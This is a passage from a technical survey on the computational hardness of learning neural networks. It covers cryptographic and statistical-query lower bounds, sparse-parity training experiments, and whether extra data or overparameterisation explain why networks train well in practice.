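The inputs in Kearns and Valiant's proof are lists of repeated squares, and almost no random string of bits has this form. Their theorem leaves open whether constant-depth networks become easy to learn on a simpler distribution. Michael Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-Specific Learning* (1993) showed that constant-depth threshold networks remain hard to learn when every input string is equally likely, even if the learner can choose which inputs to have labelled. The proof relies on the security of the Blum-Blum-Shub pseudorandom generator, which repeatedly squares a number mod N and outputs one bit each time. Naor and Reingold later showed that five layers are enough to compute pseudorandom functions, if factoring is hard.

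Kharitonov's theorem also covers constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, though these are less hard to learn. Linial, Mansour and Nisan found an algorithm that learns them on uniform inputs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n raised to a power of log n. According to Servedio, Kharitonov showed that this running time is close to the best possible, under a stronger assumption about factoring.

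Two layers are enough for hardness if the inputs may again have a special distribution. Klivans and Sherstov (2006), in *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, proved this for Blum and Rivest's AND-output network with more hidden neurons. The journal version followed in 2009. For any constant ε > 0, such as 0.01, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of n^ε halfspaces in n dimensions if certain lattice problems are hard. (This ε is unrelated to the perturbation size.)

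A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by all whole-number combinations of n given vectors. The problems are to find short nonzero vectors in the grid, and they seem to be hard in high dimensions even if the vectors may be about n^1.5 times longer than the shortest possible. Oded Regev had based cryptosystems on them. In one of these, the secret key is a list s of n numbers modulo a prime p, and a ciphertext is another such list a together with a number b. Alice, who holds the key, decrypts it by computing b − ⟨a, s⟩ mod p, where ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. A result near 0 means the bit 0, and a result near p/2 means the bit 1.

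Klivans and Sherstov write b − ⟨a, s⟩ as a weighted sum S of the ciphertext's bits, leaving out the final reduction mod p. As S increases, the decrypted bit alternates between 0 and 1. With p = 13, it is 1 for S from 3 to 9, 0 from 10 to 15, and 1 again from 16 to 22. The bit is 1 exactly when S lies outside every interval that decrypts to 0, and there are only about n log p such intervals. S lies outside the interval from 10 to 15 exactly when (S − 12½)² > 6¼. This inequality is quadratic in the ciphertext's bits, but it becomes linear if the input also contains the products of all pairs of bits. Each inequality then defines a halfspace, and the intersection of these halfspaces decrypts the message.

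Pairwise products made the XOR network easier to fit by letting a single neuron replace it. Here, they let a two-layer network perform decryption, and they don't help Eve because she can already compute them from the ciphertext. Klivans and Sherstov get from n log p halfspaces to n^ε by padding the input with useless bits, which makes the number of halfspaces small relative to the number of inputs.

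An efficient learner for these intersections would distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1. By Regev's theorem, this would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems. Klivans and Sherstov use another of Regev's systems to show that such a learner would also give an algorithm for ordinary computers, but only for lattices in which one vector is much shorter than all vectors in other directions.

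### Comparison with the NP-hardness of fitting

A large enough network gets around Blum and Rivest's theorem by memorising the examples. It could memorise Eve's examples too, but this wouldn't help it predict the bits of new messages. The cryptographic theorems are about prediction, so they also apply to larger networks and to any other kind of model that can be trained and run efficiently.

These theorems also hold for every polynomial amount of data, whereas the NP-hardness proof concerns one short list of examples. Eve can make as many examples as she has time for. If n^10 examples were enough to learn decryption efficiently, she could break the cryptosystem in polynomial time by making them and running the learner. So if the cryptosystem is secure, no polynomial number of examples is enough. The theorems also show average-case hardness, since the learner fails on randomly chosen keys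 and not just on a few exceptional ones.

However, Blum and Rivest's result needs only two hidden neurons, while the number of hidden neurons in Klivans and Sherstov's networks grows with n. Later work, which Servedio surveys, proves hardness for any number of halfspaces that grows without bound, however slowly, but under a different assumption. According to Tiegel's *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2026), nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the intersection of exactly two halfspaces.

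The stronger conclusions also need stronger assumptions. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has shown the converse, so P ≠ NP could be true even if every candidate one-way function is easy to invert on most inputs. The evidence for cryptographic assumptions is mainly that many people have tried to break them and failed. A large quantum computer could factor efficiently, which would break RSA, but nobody knows how to use one to solve the lattice problems. Breaking Regev's systems on random keys would also solve the underlying lattice problems in every case, a guarantee that RSA lacks. But theorists have reason to think that approximating the answer as loosely as these problems allow is not NP-hard, so this guarantee probably can't be used to derive the security of Regev's systems from P ≠ NP.

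Less familiar assumptions have turned out to be false. In 2014, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz used a new conjecture about random logic puzzles to derive several hardness results for learning, but Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted the conjecture soon afterwards. Servedio reports that theorists have since used the same approach to prove many hardness results from assumptions that have held up better.

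Even if all the assumptions are true, the proofs rely on hard examples built from cryptography. The labels are bits of secret messages or of functions designed to look random, so a network that recognises dogs in photographs may still be easy to learn, even though it belongs to the same class. Kharitonov's result for uniform inputs has the same limitation, because its labels also come from a cryptographic construction. The proofs also don't cover inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, a common model of ordinary numerical data.

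## Does the hardness remain when inputs and weights look ordinary?

Photographs don't resemble the ciphertexts that some hardness proofs use as inputs, so theorists have looked for hardness on simpler inputs, such as uniformly random bits, as in Kharitonov's theorem, or vectors whose coordinates are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). They have also replaced weights designed to make learning hard with random ones. Learning remains hard after either change alone, though some of the proofs only cover a restricted kind of algorithm. When inputs and weights are both random, shallow networks often become learnable.

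### Learning from averages

Many of these proofs use the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993 (journal version 1998) to study learning from noisy data. The learner picks a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the data, but never sees a labelled example. It could find out, for instance, roughly how often the third bit equals the label. Each average may be off by up to τ, the tolerance, and an adversary may choose the error. Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² random examples, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples.

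Gradient descent roughly fits this model because it uses the data only through averages. If a network h has squared error (h(x) − y)², the gradient is the average of 2(h(x) − y)∇h(x), where ∇h(x) lists how the output changes with each weight. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) splits this into two parts. The first doesn't involve the labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it without queries. The second is the average of y∇h(x), and each of its components is a correlational query, which asks for the average of the label times a function of x. The tolerance stands in for the sampling error in a real gradient. Lower bounds of this kind hold for any network the algorithm trains, however large, as long as its size is polynomial.

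The SQ model fits stochastic gradient descent (SGD) less well, because SGD updates the weights using one example or a small batch at a time. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) counts all known variants of SGD as SQ algorithms. Goel and colleagues disagree because SGD uses individual examples. They cite a proof by Abbe and Sandon that SGD on a contrived network can imitate any polynomial-time learner. An unconditional proof that SGD fails on some class that looks learnable would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

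### Why averages don't reveal a parity

The standard hard problem for SQ learners is to learn a parity function on a secret subset of n bits. The label is +1 if the subset contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. There are 2^n parities, or about 10^30 for 100 bits. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, because some bit belongs to only one of their subsets, and flipping it changes only one of the two labels. The average product of their labels over uniformly random inputs is therefore zero.

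Since y is always +1 or −1, any query can be written as a(x) + b(x)y. The average of a(x) is the same for every parity, so the answer depends on the secret parity only through its correlation with b. The parities behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of b's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with b larger than τ. For the others, the average of a(x) is an acceptable answer.

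Suppose an adversary always gives that answer. With a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million parities, so the learner needs about 10^30/10^6 = 10^24 queries. More precision doesn't reduce the total work. A tolerance of 10^−9 cuts the number of queries to about 10^12, but simulating each query would take about 10^18 examples instead of about 10^6. The product is 10^30 in both cases, as many steps as trying every parity in turn.

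This bound needs no unproven assumption, but an algorithm that looks at individual examples can avoid it. Each example is labelled "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones in the secret subset of its bits. If sᵢ is 1 when bit i is in the subset and 0 otherwise, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2. With three bits, if the input 110 gives "odd", 011 gives "odd" and 111 gives "even", the equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Subtracting the first from the third gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. For 100 bits, Gaussian elimination finds the subset from about 100 examples in around a million steps.

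So a problem can be hard for every SQ learner but easy for some other algorithm. Gaussian elimination fails if a small fraction of the labels are wrong, because adding equations spreads the errors. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning parities with random label noise, and some cryptosystems are secure only if none exists.

### One hidden layer and Gaussian inputs

Song and colleagues proved that learning some networks with one hidden layer takes exponentially many queries, for Gaussian inputs and a wider family of smooth distributions. But their proof only covers queries with fairly coarse tolerances, so, as Goel and colleagues note, it doesn't rule out gradient descent with large batches.

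Goel and colleagues removed this restriction with networks that imitate parities. The simplest uses four ReLUs to compute |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, which is positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative when they differ. With m = 2^k neurons, a similar network can depend in this way on any k chosen coordinates. Changing the sign of one of these coordinates reverses the sign of the output, while changing any other coordinate's sign has no effect. Gaussian inputs are symmetric around zero, so two networks that use different sets of k coordinates have zero correlation, just like two parities. There are about n^k such sets, and k is log₂ m. A learner that makes only correlational queries therefore needs n^Ω(log m) of them, unless their tolerance is as small as n^−Ω(log m). (The Ω means "at least a constant times".)

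Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues independently obtained a stronger bound in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020). For k neurons in d dimensions, a correlational learner needs either a tolerance of d^−Ω(k) or exponentially many queries. They arrange the ReLUs in a plane so that their contributions cancel in every simple average, then orient the plane randomly. The cancellation requires both positive and negative output weights.

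Both proofs cover gradient descent on squared error, but not queries that use the label in other ways. Vempala and Wilmes had found a reason to doubt that such proofs could extend to all queries. If any two networks in a finite family almost never give the same real-valued output on the same input, one exact example identifies the network. A learner can number the networks and use queries such as "the third binary digit of the number of the network that outputs y on input x". Every example gives the same digit, so even rough averages reveal the whole number. Evaluating such a query could take exponential time, but the SQ model doesn't count that time.

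Goel and colleagues avoided the trick by turning the network's output into the probability of a yes-or-no label. Their bound for this noisy version covers all SQ learners. The question remained open for exact real-valued labels until 2022.

### Hardness for all efficient algorithms

Hardness for algorithms outside the SQ model again needs a cryptographic assumption. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) uses generators in which each output bit depends on only a constant number k of the seed's bits. The k positions used for each output bit are public, and the same fixed rule combines the bits at those positions. One candidate rule XORs a few bits with the majority of a few others. The assumption is that the outputs still look random to every efficient algorithm.

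This becomes a learning problem if the input encodes k positions and the label is the corresponding output bit. A learner that predicts new labels would show that the outputs aren't random. To make the inputs look ordinary, Daniely and Vardi draw them at random. When an input happens to encode a list of positions, they replace it with a random list from the generator and attach its output bit. Otherwise they attach a fixed label. The generator's lists are random too, so the substitution doesn't change the distribution of inputs. With variations on this method, they show that ReLU networks with three hidden layers are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs, even if the number of neurons grows only like a tiny power of n. (They call the depth 3 because they count layers of ReLUs, including the output neuron.)

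*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of hidden layers to two. The proof starts from a function f on bits that is already hard to learn. Given an example (x, f(x)), the eavesdropper draws the absolute values of n Gaussian numbers and uses the bits of x as their signs, which produces an ordinary Gaussian vector. A ReLU network with moderate weights can recover the signs unless a number is very close to zero, because the network's output can't jump there. The construction therefore makes the network output zero for vectors containing such a number and f(x) for the rest. The eavesdropper can compute this label from the example without knowing f, so an efficient learner for the networks would also learn f.

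Applied to parities, the method proves unconditionally that no SQ learner of any kind can efficiently reach a small squared error, even with exact labels. Vempala and Wilmes's trick doesn't work here because any two of these networks agree on a sizeable fraction of inputs. But Gaussian elimination would still learn this family, using the inputs whose coordinates are all well away from zero.

Chen and colleagues applied the same method to learning with rounding to cover other algorithms. The secret is a list s of numbers modulo q, the input is a random list a, and the label is ⟨a, s⟩ mod q rounded to a coarser scale. This resembles Regev's cryptosystem, with rounding in place of random errors. An efficient learner for their networks would give an almost polynomial-time algorithm for recognising such labels. They also proved that some deeper networks with a constant number of layers are hard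 to learn even if the learner can choose the inputs. A learner that can choose the inputs can learn networks with one hidden layer in polynomial time.

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves that no efficient algorithm can learn networks with one hidden layer from random examples when the labels contain a little Gaussian noise, assuming that a continuous version of Regev's problem is hard. The proof first shows that a single neuron with a periodic output is hard to learn, then uses a layer of ReLUs to imitate that neuron. Earlier work needed noise chosen by an adversary. The noise matters here because, as Chen and colleagues point out, several recent algorithms use lattice methods to solve continuous problems that no SQ algorithm can solve.

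Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All You Need*, claims that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn under a more standard assumption, that quantum computers can't solve certain lattice problems in the worst case. The inputs are uniform on a finite grid, the labels are exact, and even a quantum learner can't get the squared error down to 1/100. The proof uses a constant number of threshold layers to build a weak pseudorandom function, one that looks random at random inputs. Unlike existing proofs for learning with rounding, Qian's construction doesn't require fixing a limit on the number of examples before choosing the parameters.

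The proof is long and new, so it warrants some caution. An AI-generated computer check covers one central theorem, and Qian inspected only whether its main statement matches the paper and whether it compiles without gaps. The construction also requires impractically large inputs. It turns a secret of N numbers into inputs with more than (N + 2)^160 coordinates, so a secret of eight numbers would need over 10^160 coordinates. Qian expects that a finer analysis could reduce this size.

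Even a single threshold neuron is hard to learn when labels are arbitrary. Gaussian inputs help. With them, known algorithms come within any fixed margin of the best halfspace's accuracy in polynomial time, whereas on arbitrary inputs even 51% accuracy can be infeasible. But the exponent of d in the running time grows as the margin shrinks. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, show that this growth is nearly unavoidable even if the hyperplane must pass through the origin. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives the first SQ lower bounds for an easier goal, where the learner is compared only with halfspaces that do well after small random changes to the inputs.

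### Random weights

In all these proofs the inputs are ordinary, but the weights are carefully designed. The weights of trained networks may have some typical property that makes learning easy. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, looked for such a property by drawing the weights of about log² n hidden neurons at random. The network adds the neurons' outputs and clips the sum to between 0 and 1. They proved that no efficient algorithm can learn most of these networks on every input distribution, assuming that it is hard to tell random logic puzzles from solvable ones. So no property shared by at least 90% of the random networks is enough to make learning easy. But an adversary chooses the input distribution after seeing the weights, so the inputs may be very strange.

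Deep networks with random weights can be hard to learn even when the inputs are simple. In *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019), Das and colleagues studied threshold-type neurons and bit strings drawn uniformly from one side of a hyperplane. They showed that the correlation between a random network and any fixed function falls exponentially with depth, so no efficient SQ algorithm can learn the network once the depth grows faster than log n. Agarwal and colleagues extended the result to ReLUs and other neurons in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020). These networks are hard to learn because each random layer pushes different inputs further apart, until the outputs for similar inputs are almost unrelated. A useful image classifier has to treat similar images alike, so these networks are a poor model of trained ones.

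| Proof | Networks | Inputs | Labels | Which learners fail, and on what assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, 2020 | One hidden layer | Gaussian | Exact | Correlational SQ; no assumption |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020 | One hidden layer, mixed-sign output weights | Gaussian | Exact | Correlational SQ; no assumption |
| Das and colleagues, 2019 | Deeper than log n, random weights | Uniform bits on one side of a hyperplane | Exact | SQ; no assumption |
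| Daniely and Vardi, 2020 | One hidden layer, random weights | Arbitrary | Exact | All efficient; random logic puzzles |
| Daniely and Vardi, 2021 | Three hidden layers | Gaussian | Exact | All efficient; local pseudorandom generators |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Two hidden layers | Gaussian | Exact | SQ, no assumption; all efficient, learning with rounding |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | One hidden layer | Gaussian | Small Gaussian noise | All efficient; continuous version of Regev's problem |
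| Qian, 2026 | Two hidden layers | Uniform grid | Exact | All efficient, including quantum; worst-case lattice problems |

### Networks that can be learned

None of the proofs in the table applies to a shallow network with both random weights and Gaussian inputs, and some such networks can be learned efficiently. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe earlier algorithms that efficiently recover a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on Gaussian inputs if its output weights are positive and its hidden neurons' weight vectors point in sufficiently different directions. A modest number of random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so they easily meet the second condition. Apart from the clipping, Daniely and Vardi's random networks are of this kind, which suggests that they are hard to learn because of the strange inputs.

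Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave an algorithm that works for any weight vectors, as long as the output weights are positive. Before this, the problem was open even for three neurons. A network with k neurons depends on its input only through k directions. For every pair of coordinates, the algorithm averages the label times the product of the two coordinates, then subtracts the part that would be there without any network. The resulting table of numbers is positive along the k important directions and zero along directions perpendicular to all of them. The algorithm uses the table to find these directions approximately, then searches for the network in k dimensions instead of d. The search takes (k/ε)^O(k²) steps for an error of ε, so the total is polynomial when k is at most about √(log d).

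With mixed signs, the important directions can cancel out of the average, which is how the SQ lower bound arises. In 2020, Chen, Klivans and Meka avoided this by averaging only over examples with large labels, which is an SQ method but not a correlational one. It learns networks of any depth without bias terms (the constants added to each neuron's sum), in time polynomial in d if the network's size and the target error are fixed. The power of d doesn't grow with the number of neurons. It must grow for gradient descent on squared error, so the usual training method is provably worse than the best one for these small networks.

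*Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023), by Chen, Dou and colleagues, then gave an algorithm that learns networks with any constant number of neurons and arbitrary output weights on Gaussian inputs, in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. On arbitrary inputs, Daniely and Vardi's 2021 paper shows that the running time must be at least about n^(βk) for k neurons, for a constant β. Under a specific conjecture about the generator, β can be 1/21, so 210 neurons would need at least n^10 steps. Gaussian inputs therefore remove the worst of the difficulty, though some networks with few neurons still take a lot of computation to learn.

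### Training networks on sparse parities

SQ bounds don't strictly apply to SGD, so real training could do better than they predict. Experiments that test this mostly use sparse parities, in which only k of the n bits matter. There are then about n^k/k! possible subsets (exactly 161,700 for n = 100 and k = 3). For fixed k, the calculation for parities gives a total computation of about n^k.

In 2022, Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network on small instances of this problem. The networks learned after about n^O(k) steps, close to the SQ bound. Their accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. But, as *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) recounts, training had been making gradual progress towards the relevant bits before the error began to fall.

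Training starts slowly because, in a typical untrained network, the gradient for a weight on a relevant bit differs from the others by only about n^(−(k−1)/2). An average over m examples contains noise of about 1/√m, so the difference stands out only when m reaches about n^(k−1). The same number appears in later theory. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), Abbe and colleagues conjectured that standard networks need at least about n^(k−1) steps of SGD when k is at least 2, and Kou and colleagues showed that a variant of SGD succeeds with about log n steps on batches of roughly n^(k−1) examples. Each step also processes all n bits, so the total computation is again about n^k. With 100 bits, each additional relevant bit multiplies the computation by about 100.

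Newer experiments still use small instances. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which proposes a faster training method, tests two relevant bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) derives a requirement on the network from the number of possible subsets. For a broad class of training methods, the network's neurons must respond in sufficiently varied ways before training starts, so adding neurons that all do nearly the same thing doesn't help.

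Gaussian elimination would solve any of these noiseless problems with about n examples, however many bits matter. Abbe and Sandon's result means that SGD could in principle run such an algorithm on a specially built network, but there is no sign that ordinary training finds it. The SQ model therefore predicts the behaviour of real networks well on this problem, although it doesn't strictly cover them.

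Sparse parity on uniform bits is unusually hard to learn step by step, though. As *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) points out, the label has no correlation with any smaller group of the relevant bits, so a network's predictions don't improve until it has found all of them. But Daniely and Malach proved that gradient methods can efficiently train networks with one hidden layer on sparse parities under certain other input distributions, including in cases where a linear classifier on fixed features would be inefficient.

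## If learning is so hard, why do networks train well, and is more data the reason?

In January 2014, Shalev-Shwartz, a learning theorist who had proved some of the hardness results, gave a talk called *On the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning*, which included a slide titled "Theory-Practice Gap". He pointed out that networks with a single hidden layer are already hard to train in theory, but in practice engineers successfully train networks with up to 20 layers.

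Popular accounts credit data and computing power for how well networks train. Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* says backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient, is back "with a big data bang" and without a scientific breakthrough. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, Patrick Winston of MIT calls faster computers the most important enabler of deep learning. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) lists large datasets among the changes that revived neural networks, along with better hardware, architectures, neurons and starting weights. It adds that Blum and Rivest's theorem concerns the worst case, so the theorem doesn't imply that practical training problems are hard.

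These accounts conflate several claims. More examples might make it easier to search for a good classifier. Networks larger than the task requires might be easier to fit. Computers might have become fast enough to overcome the difficulty, or the tasks people care about might never have been hard.

Faster computers are the weakest of these explanations. If the best algorithm takes 2^n steps, a computer a million times faster can only handle inputs 20 bits longer in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. If the algorithm takes n³ steps, the same computer can handle inputs 100 times longer. So the large gains from better hardware are some evidence that the tasks were already tractable.

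Data can also replace an expert's knowledge of which features to use, a benefit that has little to do with running time. Shalev-Shwartz places expert systems, classifiers with hand-designed features and deep networks on a scale from more prior knowledge to more data. Any function that a computer can evaluate in T steps can also be computed by some network with about T layers and T² neurons, and about T² examples are enough to learn it if running time doesn't matter. But this doesn't explain how training finds the right weights.

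### Running time as a function of data

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer (2012), in *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time*, turned the claim about examples into a precise question. Fix a class of functions H and a margin of error ε (which here has nothing to do with the perturbation size). They define T(m) as the smallest number of steps t for which some algorithm does the following, whatever the distribution of the data:

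- It takes m random examples and runs for at most t steps.
- Its predictor has an expected error of at most ε more than the best function in H.

The predictor can have any form, so this covers improper learning. It must also run in at most t steps on each new input, so an algorithm can't postpone all its work until prediction time.

If m is below the sample complexity, no algorithm succeeds and T(m) is infinite. Beyond that point, T(m) cannot rise as m grows, because an algorithm can ignore examples it doesn't need. This doesn't determine how far T(m) falls.

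One example is the OR of three conjunctions, or 3-term DNF formula, over d bits. There are at most 3^(3d) such formulas, so about d/ε examples are enough if time doesn't matter. Finding a formula that fits them is NP-hard. But multiplying out the formula gives an AND of clauses, which the conjunction algorithm can learn quickly by treating each clause as an input bit. For instance, (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ OR x₄ equals (x₁ OR x₃ OR x₄) AND (x₂ OR x₃ OR x₄).

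The drawback is a much larger class. There are (2d)³ ways to pick a clause's three conditions in order, so the guarantee now requires about d³/ε examples. Ignoring constants, that is ten million examples instead of a thousand for d = 100 and ε = 0.1.

The counting bound for finite classes gives similar figures with the constants included. Many triples produce the same clause, so there are about 1.3 million distinct clauses. With a 1% chance of failure, about 3,300 examples are enough for the original class and about 9 million for the enlarged one. Checking every clause against every example takes around 10^13 operations, which is feasible. Trying the original formulas one by one could take 3^300 attempts, or about 10^143.

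Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the extra data are necessary, for two reasons. Nobody has ruled out an efficient improper learner that needs only about d/ε examples. The conjunction algorithm may also need fewer than d³/ε examples, because the new input bits all depend on the same d original bits, which might make them easier to learn from than the general bound implies.

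The first of these worries came true for another problem in the same paper, learning a ranking of d items from noisy comparisons of pairs. About d log d/ε² examples are enough without a time limit, but the obvious search goes through all d! rankings. Storing a separate answer for every pair is easy, but takes about d²/ε² examples. Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz then found a polynomial-time algorithm that needs only about d log³ d/ε² examples, so the extra data isn't needed to make the task tractable. It still makes the task faster, since their algorithm takes roughly d⁴ steps and storing an answer for every pair takes roughly d².

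### Problems where extra data provably help

To prove that more data are needed, one has to rule out every efficient algorithm on the smaller sample. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron first did this in 1998, using cryptography, for a problem without noise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended the idea to the agnostic case.

Their construction uses a one-way permutation P, which scrambles n-bit strings without ever sending two strings to the same place and is hard to undo. In the basic case, there is a secret string x, and every input contains the scrambled secret P(x) and a fresh random string r. The label says whether the number of places where x and r both have a 1 is odd or even. The difficulty depends on the number of examples:

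- With very few examples and unlimited time, a learner can recover x by trying all 2^n strings until one scrambles to P(x).
- With about log n examples, no efficient learner succeeds if P is one-way.
- With about n/ε² examples, an efficient learner succeeds by Gaussian elimination, as it would with any noiseless parity.

The proof of the middle claim uses a code-breaker who sees only P(x). The code-breaker makes up log₂ n random strings r and guesses each label by tossing a coin. With probability 1/n, all the guesses are right and the learner receives a genuine training set. Its predictor then reveals information about x, which can be used to invert P by a theorem of Goldreich and Levin. The method fails with n examples because the chance of guessing every label correctly drops to 2^−n.

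The extra examples help in this problem because they reveal the secret. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the problem synthetic and say that finding a natural one is a major open question.

Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) gave an answer a year later in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*. Their inputs have n entries, of which at most three are nonzero, and each nonzero entry is 1 or −1. An advertiser predicting clicks from short search queries might have such data, with one entry for each word in the language. The task is to predict labels, which may be noisy, almost as well as the best halfspace does.

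With no limit on computing time, about n/ε² examples are enough. An efficient algorithm can succeed with about n²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 words and ε = 0.1, that is ten billion examples instead of one million. A cruder efficient method stores the majority label for every possible input, but needs about n³/ε² examples for its guarantee. The theorem is that, if an assumption by Uriel Feige about random logic formulas is true, no efficient algorithm can succeed with a number of examples proportional to n/ε².

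The formulas are random 3CNFs, in which each clause is an OR of three conditions. With enough clauses per variable, a random formula is almost certainly far from satisfiable. Feige's 2002 assumption is that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish such formulas from nearly satisfiable ones when the number of clauses is a large constant times the number of variables. This assumption is narrower than the conjecture that Daniely and colleagues introduced in 2014 and others refuted.

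The proof uses a related kind of formula, in which a clause holds when at least two of its three conditions do. For example, the clause with the conditions "x₁ is true", "x₅ is false" and "x₇ is true" becomes two examples. One is a vector with 1, −1 and 1 in places 1, 5 and 7 and 0 elsewhere, labelled positive. The other is the negative of that vector, labelled negative. An assignment of true and false becomes a list of weights, with 1 for true and −1 for false. The halfspace with these weights classifies both examples correctly if and only if the assignment satisfies the clause.

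If some assignment satisfies most of the clauses, some halfspace predicts most of the labels, and an efficient learner has to do nearly as well. In a random formula, each vector is equally likely to have a positive or negative label, so a learner that has seen only a small part of the list can't predict the rest better than chance, whatever form its answer takes. The learner's error rate would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula.

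Under a stronger assumption, the same proof shows that even n^1.499/ε² examples are too few. The proof can't raise this bound much further, because a known efficient algorithm refutes random formulas with about n^1.5 clauses. The range between n^1.5 and n² is open. With at most two nonzero entries instead of three, about n log³ n/ε² examples are enough for an efficient algorithm, so most of the gap disappears.

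More data can make an intractable learning problem tractable. But the proven examples are a cryptographic puzzle and a single neuron with sparse inputs, and they don't show that more data made deep networks tractable to train.

### Networks larger than the task requires

Engineers also make the search easier by enlarging the network. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) lists this among the tricks that make training work in practice. In an experiment presented in his talk, Shalev-Shwartz generated inputs with 150 coordinates, labelled them with a random network of 60 hidden ReLUs, and trained new networks with 1, 2, 4 and 8 times as many hidden ReLUs. The larger networks were easier to fit.

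Counting equations and unknowns shows why larger networks are easier to fit to training data. Suppose a network has k hidden neurons with fixed random weights, and its output is a weighted sum of theirs. Each training example then gives one linear equation in the k output weights. With 1,000 examples and two neurons, there are 1,000 equations in two unknowns, so a fit is possible only if the hidden weights are exactly right, and finding those weights is the hard part. With 1,000 neurons, there are as many unknowns as equations. For distinct inputs and random ReLUs with bias terms, the equations will usually have a solution if k is large enough, and solving them by linear algebra requires no search over the hidden weights.

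Real training adjusts all the weights by gradient descent, which could get stuck at a bad local minimum, a point where every small change increases the error although much better weights exist elsewhere. *Optimization for deep learning* (Sun, 2019) surveys the theory of when this happens. For extremely wide networks, theorists have proved that gradient descent can fit the training data exactly. With so many neurons, each weight has to move only a tiny distance to fit the data. Over that distance, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, so the squared error is nearly bowl-shaped and gradient descent reaches the bottom. The early proofs required widths that grow like a high power of the number of examples, which makes the networks far wider than those people use. The proofs also describe networks whose hidden neurons barely change, while useful networks seem to learn new features.

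A large enough network can fit its training data even when the labels are unpredictable. If someone labels 1,000 photographs by tossing a coin, the network can fit all of them but will be right only half the time on new photographs labeled the same way.

The classical guarantees against such memorisation require a lot of data for large networks. Shalev-Shwartz's lecture *Neural Networks* gives the standard measure of a class's richness, the VC dimension, which determines how many examples are enough for any learner that fits them. For threshold networks with E connections, it is at most about E log E. For sigmoid networks, it is at least about E². If each weight is a 32-bit number, the simpler counting bound gives 220 million examples for a network with a million weights and an error of 10%. The DNF example meets a requirement of this kind, with 9 million examples for 1.3 million clauses.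 A network wide enough to fit any labels has more weights than examples, so these bounds give no guarantee about its predictions.

Some enlargements do come with a guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz considers networks whose neurons square their weighted sum. With one hidden layer, the output is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, however many neurons there are. A linear classifier that receives all products of two inputs can therefore represent every such network, and fitting it is easy, although finding the original network's weights is still hard. Each further layer doubles the degree, so with 100 inputs the classifier needs about 5,000 products for one hidden layer, 4.6 million for two and 350 billion for three.

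Polynomials can also approximate sigmoid networks. If the depth is constant and the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights sum to at most a constant, the class is efficiently learnable, so restricting the weights can remove the hardness. But this theorem doesn't explain why networks train well in practice. Shalev-Shwartz concedes that the algorithms with these guarantees are impractical, while the successful networks are trained by SGD, which has no such guarantee.

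### Where more data cannot help

The successful cases all use a larger class of functions that contains the target function or a close approximation. An efficient algorithm can search this larger class, and learning it takes only polynomially more examples. When such a class exists, plentiful data can let the learner avoid the hard problem of finding a function in the original class.

No such class exists for the cryptographic problems, because Kearns and Valiant's theorem holds even if the learner gets any polynomial number of examples and can give its answer in any form. T(m) therefore stays above every polynomial however large m is. An efficient algorithm wouldn't have time to read more than polynomially many examples.

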